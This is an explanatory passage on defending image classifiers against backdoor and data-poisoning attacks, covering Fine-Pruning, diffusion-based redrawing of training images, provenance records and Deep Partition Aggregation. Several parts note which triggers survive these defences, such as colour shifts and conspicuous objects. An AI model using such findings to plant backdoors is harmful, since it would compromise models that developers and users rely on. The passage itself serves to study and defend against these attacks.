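Fine-Pruning did worse against a trigger that shifts an image's colours. Jiang and colleagues removed neurons until accuracy had dropped by over eight percentage points, but the attack's success rate was still higher than the model's accuracy on clean pictures. They also tried adding a random colour shift to each input. This helped only when the shift was roughly opposite to the trigger's, and it sometimes made the attack more successful.

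Even if the known trigger stops working, part of the backdoor may remain. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired models until the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10. New patterns designed to produce similar internal responses still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. These patterns could change each colour value by up to 32/255, which is enough to fool many models that have no backdoor, so the figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived.

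### Redrawing the training pictures

Another approach is to replace every training picture without deciding which are poisoned. In *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023) train a "teacher" model on the original data. They then use a diffusion model to make a new version of each picture, and train a "student" model on the new pictures using both the original labels and the teacher's predictions.

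With ten ImageNet classes, this cut the success rate of a chequered patch from 99.9% to 1.1%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one percentage point. More striking triggers sometimes survived. A blue square still succeeded 97.5% of the time because the diffusion model tended to draw similar squares in its new pictures.

The teacher can also pass on the backdoor. With 100 classes and a faint Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, the student responded to the trigger 84.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a student trained on the same new pictures without the teacher. Leaving out the teacher is a poor solution because it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 72.2% to 53.5% and made some patches work much better.

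Struppek and colleagues expect the method to work best against inconspicuous triggers, which the diffusion model is unlikely to reproduce. Ordinary objects are harder to handle as triggers because a good variation of an image will probably include them. For example, a variation of an image of a dog with a poppy is likely to contain a poppy, and the teacher may then predict the attacker's label.

A colour shift could survive for a different reason. To keep colours realistic, the method adjusts each new picture x̂ to match the original x:

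x̂′ = (x̂ − mean(x̂)) / spread(x̂) × spread(x) + mean(x)

Adding t to every pixel of x raises its mean by t and leaves its spread unchanged. If the software does this calculation separately for each colour, it copies t into the new picture. Struppek and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

Redrawing also leaves the false labels in place. It takes slightly less than a second per picture, so one machine would take over eleven days to redraw a million pictures.

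### Limiting who can add pictures, and how many

*Provenance records* list where each picture came from, who supplied it and whether the file has changed since. They can show that all the pictures with a poppy came from one account, which would make a suspicious correlation much easier to interpret. They also let a developer remove everything that account supplied.

A picture with an accurate record of its origin can still be poisoned, because the record shows only who supplied the file. An attacker can supply pictures through many accounts, and pictures collected from the web often have no reliable record. A developer who accepts only well-documented pictures may lose much of the data.

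Limiting how much data each supplier contributes can restrict the number of poisons, and some defences offer guarantees based on that number. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each new picture. Which part an example goes into depends only on that example, so adding a poison affects only one model.

If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, each added poison can at worst move one vote from the first to the second. With P poisons, the winner stays ahead as long as

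P < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

This has the same form as the earlier guarantee against norm-bounded changes, with the number of poisons in place of the pixel distance.

However, each model trains on little data. To guarantee that 200 poisons can't change the winning answer, it needs a lead of more than 400 votes, which requires at least 401 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 20,200 examples above among them would leave each with about 50. For the 50 poisons in the face collection of Chen and colleagues, 101 models would be enough if they all agreed. Each would train on about 5,900 photographs, or four or five per person.

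Training many models on small parts of the data can take little more computing than training one on all of it, but every model must then process each new picture. Voting also works better for fixed labels than for the answers of vision-language models, because 401 models will rarely write the same sentence.
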